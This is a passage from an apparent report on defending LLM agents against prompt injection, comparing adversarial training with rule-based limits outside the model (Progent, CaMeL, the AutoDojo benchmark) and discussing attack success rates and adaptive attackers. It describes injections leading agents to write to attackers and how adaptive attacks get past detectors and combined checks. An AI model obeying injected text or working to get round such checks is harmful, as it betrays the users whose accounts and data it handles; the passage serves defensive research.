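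The evidence is mixed on whether attacking Gemini 2.5 takes more effort than attacking Gemini 2.0. In three of the six comparisons, the attacker needed fewer queries to find its best injection against Gemini 2.5, although that injection worked less often. A low success rate also deters attackers only if each attempt takes substantial resources or failures get them caught. An injection with a 0.2% success rate would still succeed about 2,000 times if agents read it a million times.

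### Limits enforced outside the model

The other interpretation is that training repairs only known weaknesses, so something outside the model must limit what the agent can do. KataGo's repeated losses to new versions of the same attack support this, as does the 94.6% attack success rate against Gemini's calendar tool. Shi and colleagues call adversarial training "necessary but not sufficient" and add that their training and tests used the same attack methods, so the protection against other methods is unknown.

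An outside limit is usually an ordinary program that checks each action before it takes effect. For example, it might let an agent send email only to addresses that the user supplied. An injection may still cause the model to write to the attacker, but the program will block the message. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare this with database security in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Developers stopped attackers from inserting commands into databases by separating commands from data, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text.

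*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests defences against an attacker that adapts to each one. The two most robust systems it tested restrict where an agent can get the values it passes to its tools. Defences that try to detect malicious text are at a disadvantage because the attacker can always adapt to the latest detector.

Yet Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested outside limits mostly on fixed attacks, just as they once tested the defences that later failed. They ran a small adaptive test of one system, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test used one small model and one hand-written type of attack. Since the adapted attack did no better than the fixed ones, it may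 have been weak.

Limits can also block useful work. CaMeL, another system of this kind, completed 77% of tasks in a test with attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks require the agent to act on a stranger's text. If a user asks it to pay an emailed invoice, it has to take the account number from the email. A strict limit would block the payment, and a looser one would require the agent to ask the user to check the number.

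The acceptable level of risk depends on what the agent can do. When Anthropic reported in August 2025 that safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%, Willison (2025), a software developer, called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". According to Tech Digest, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in December 2025 to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injection, because they may never be able to prevent it entirely. OpenAI also recommends that users keep its agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

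Developers can combine training with outside limits, but they can't assume that the two fail independently. If 2% of attacks fool the model and the outside check misses 4% of harmful actions, multiplying the rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.08%. But an adaptive attacker will look for attacks that get past both, so the real rate could be much higher.
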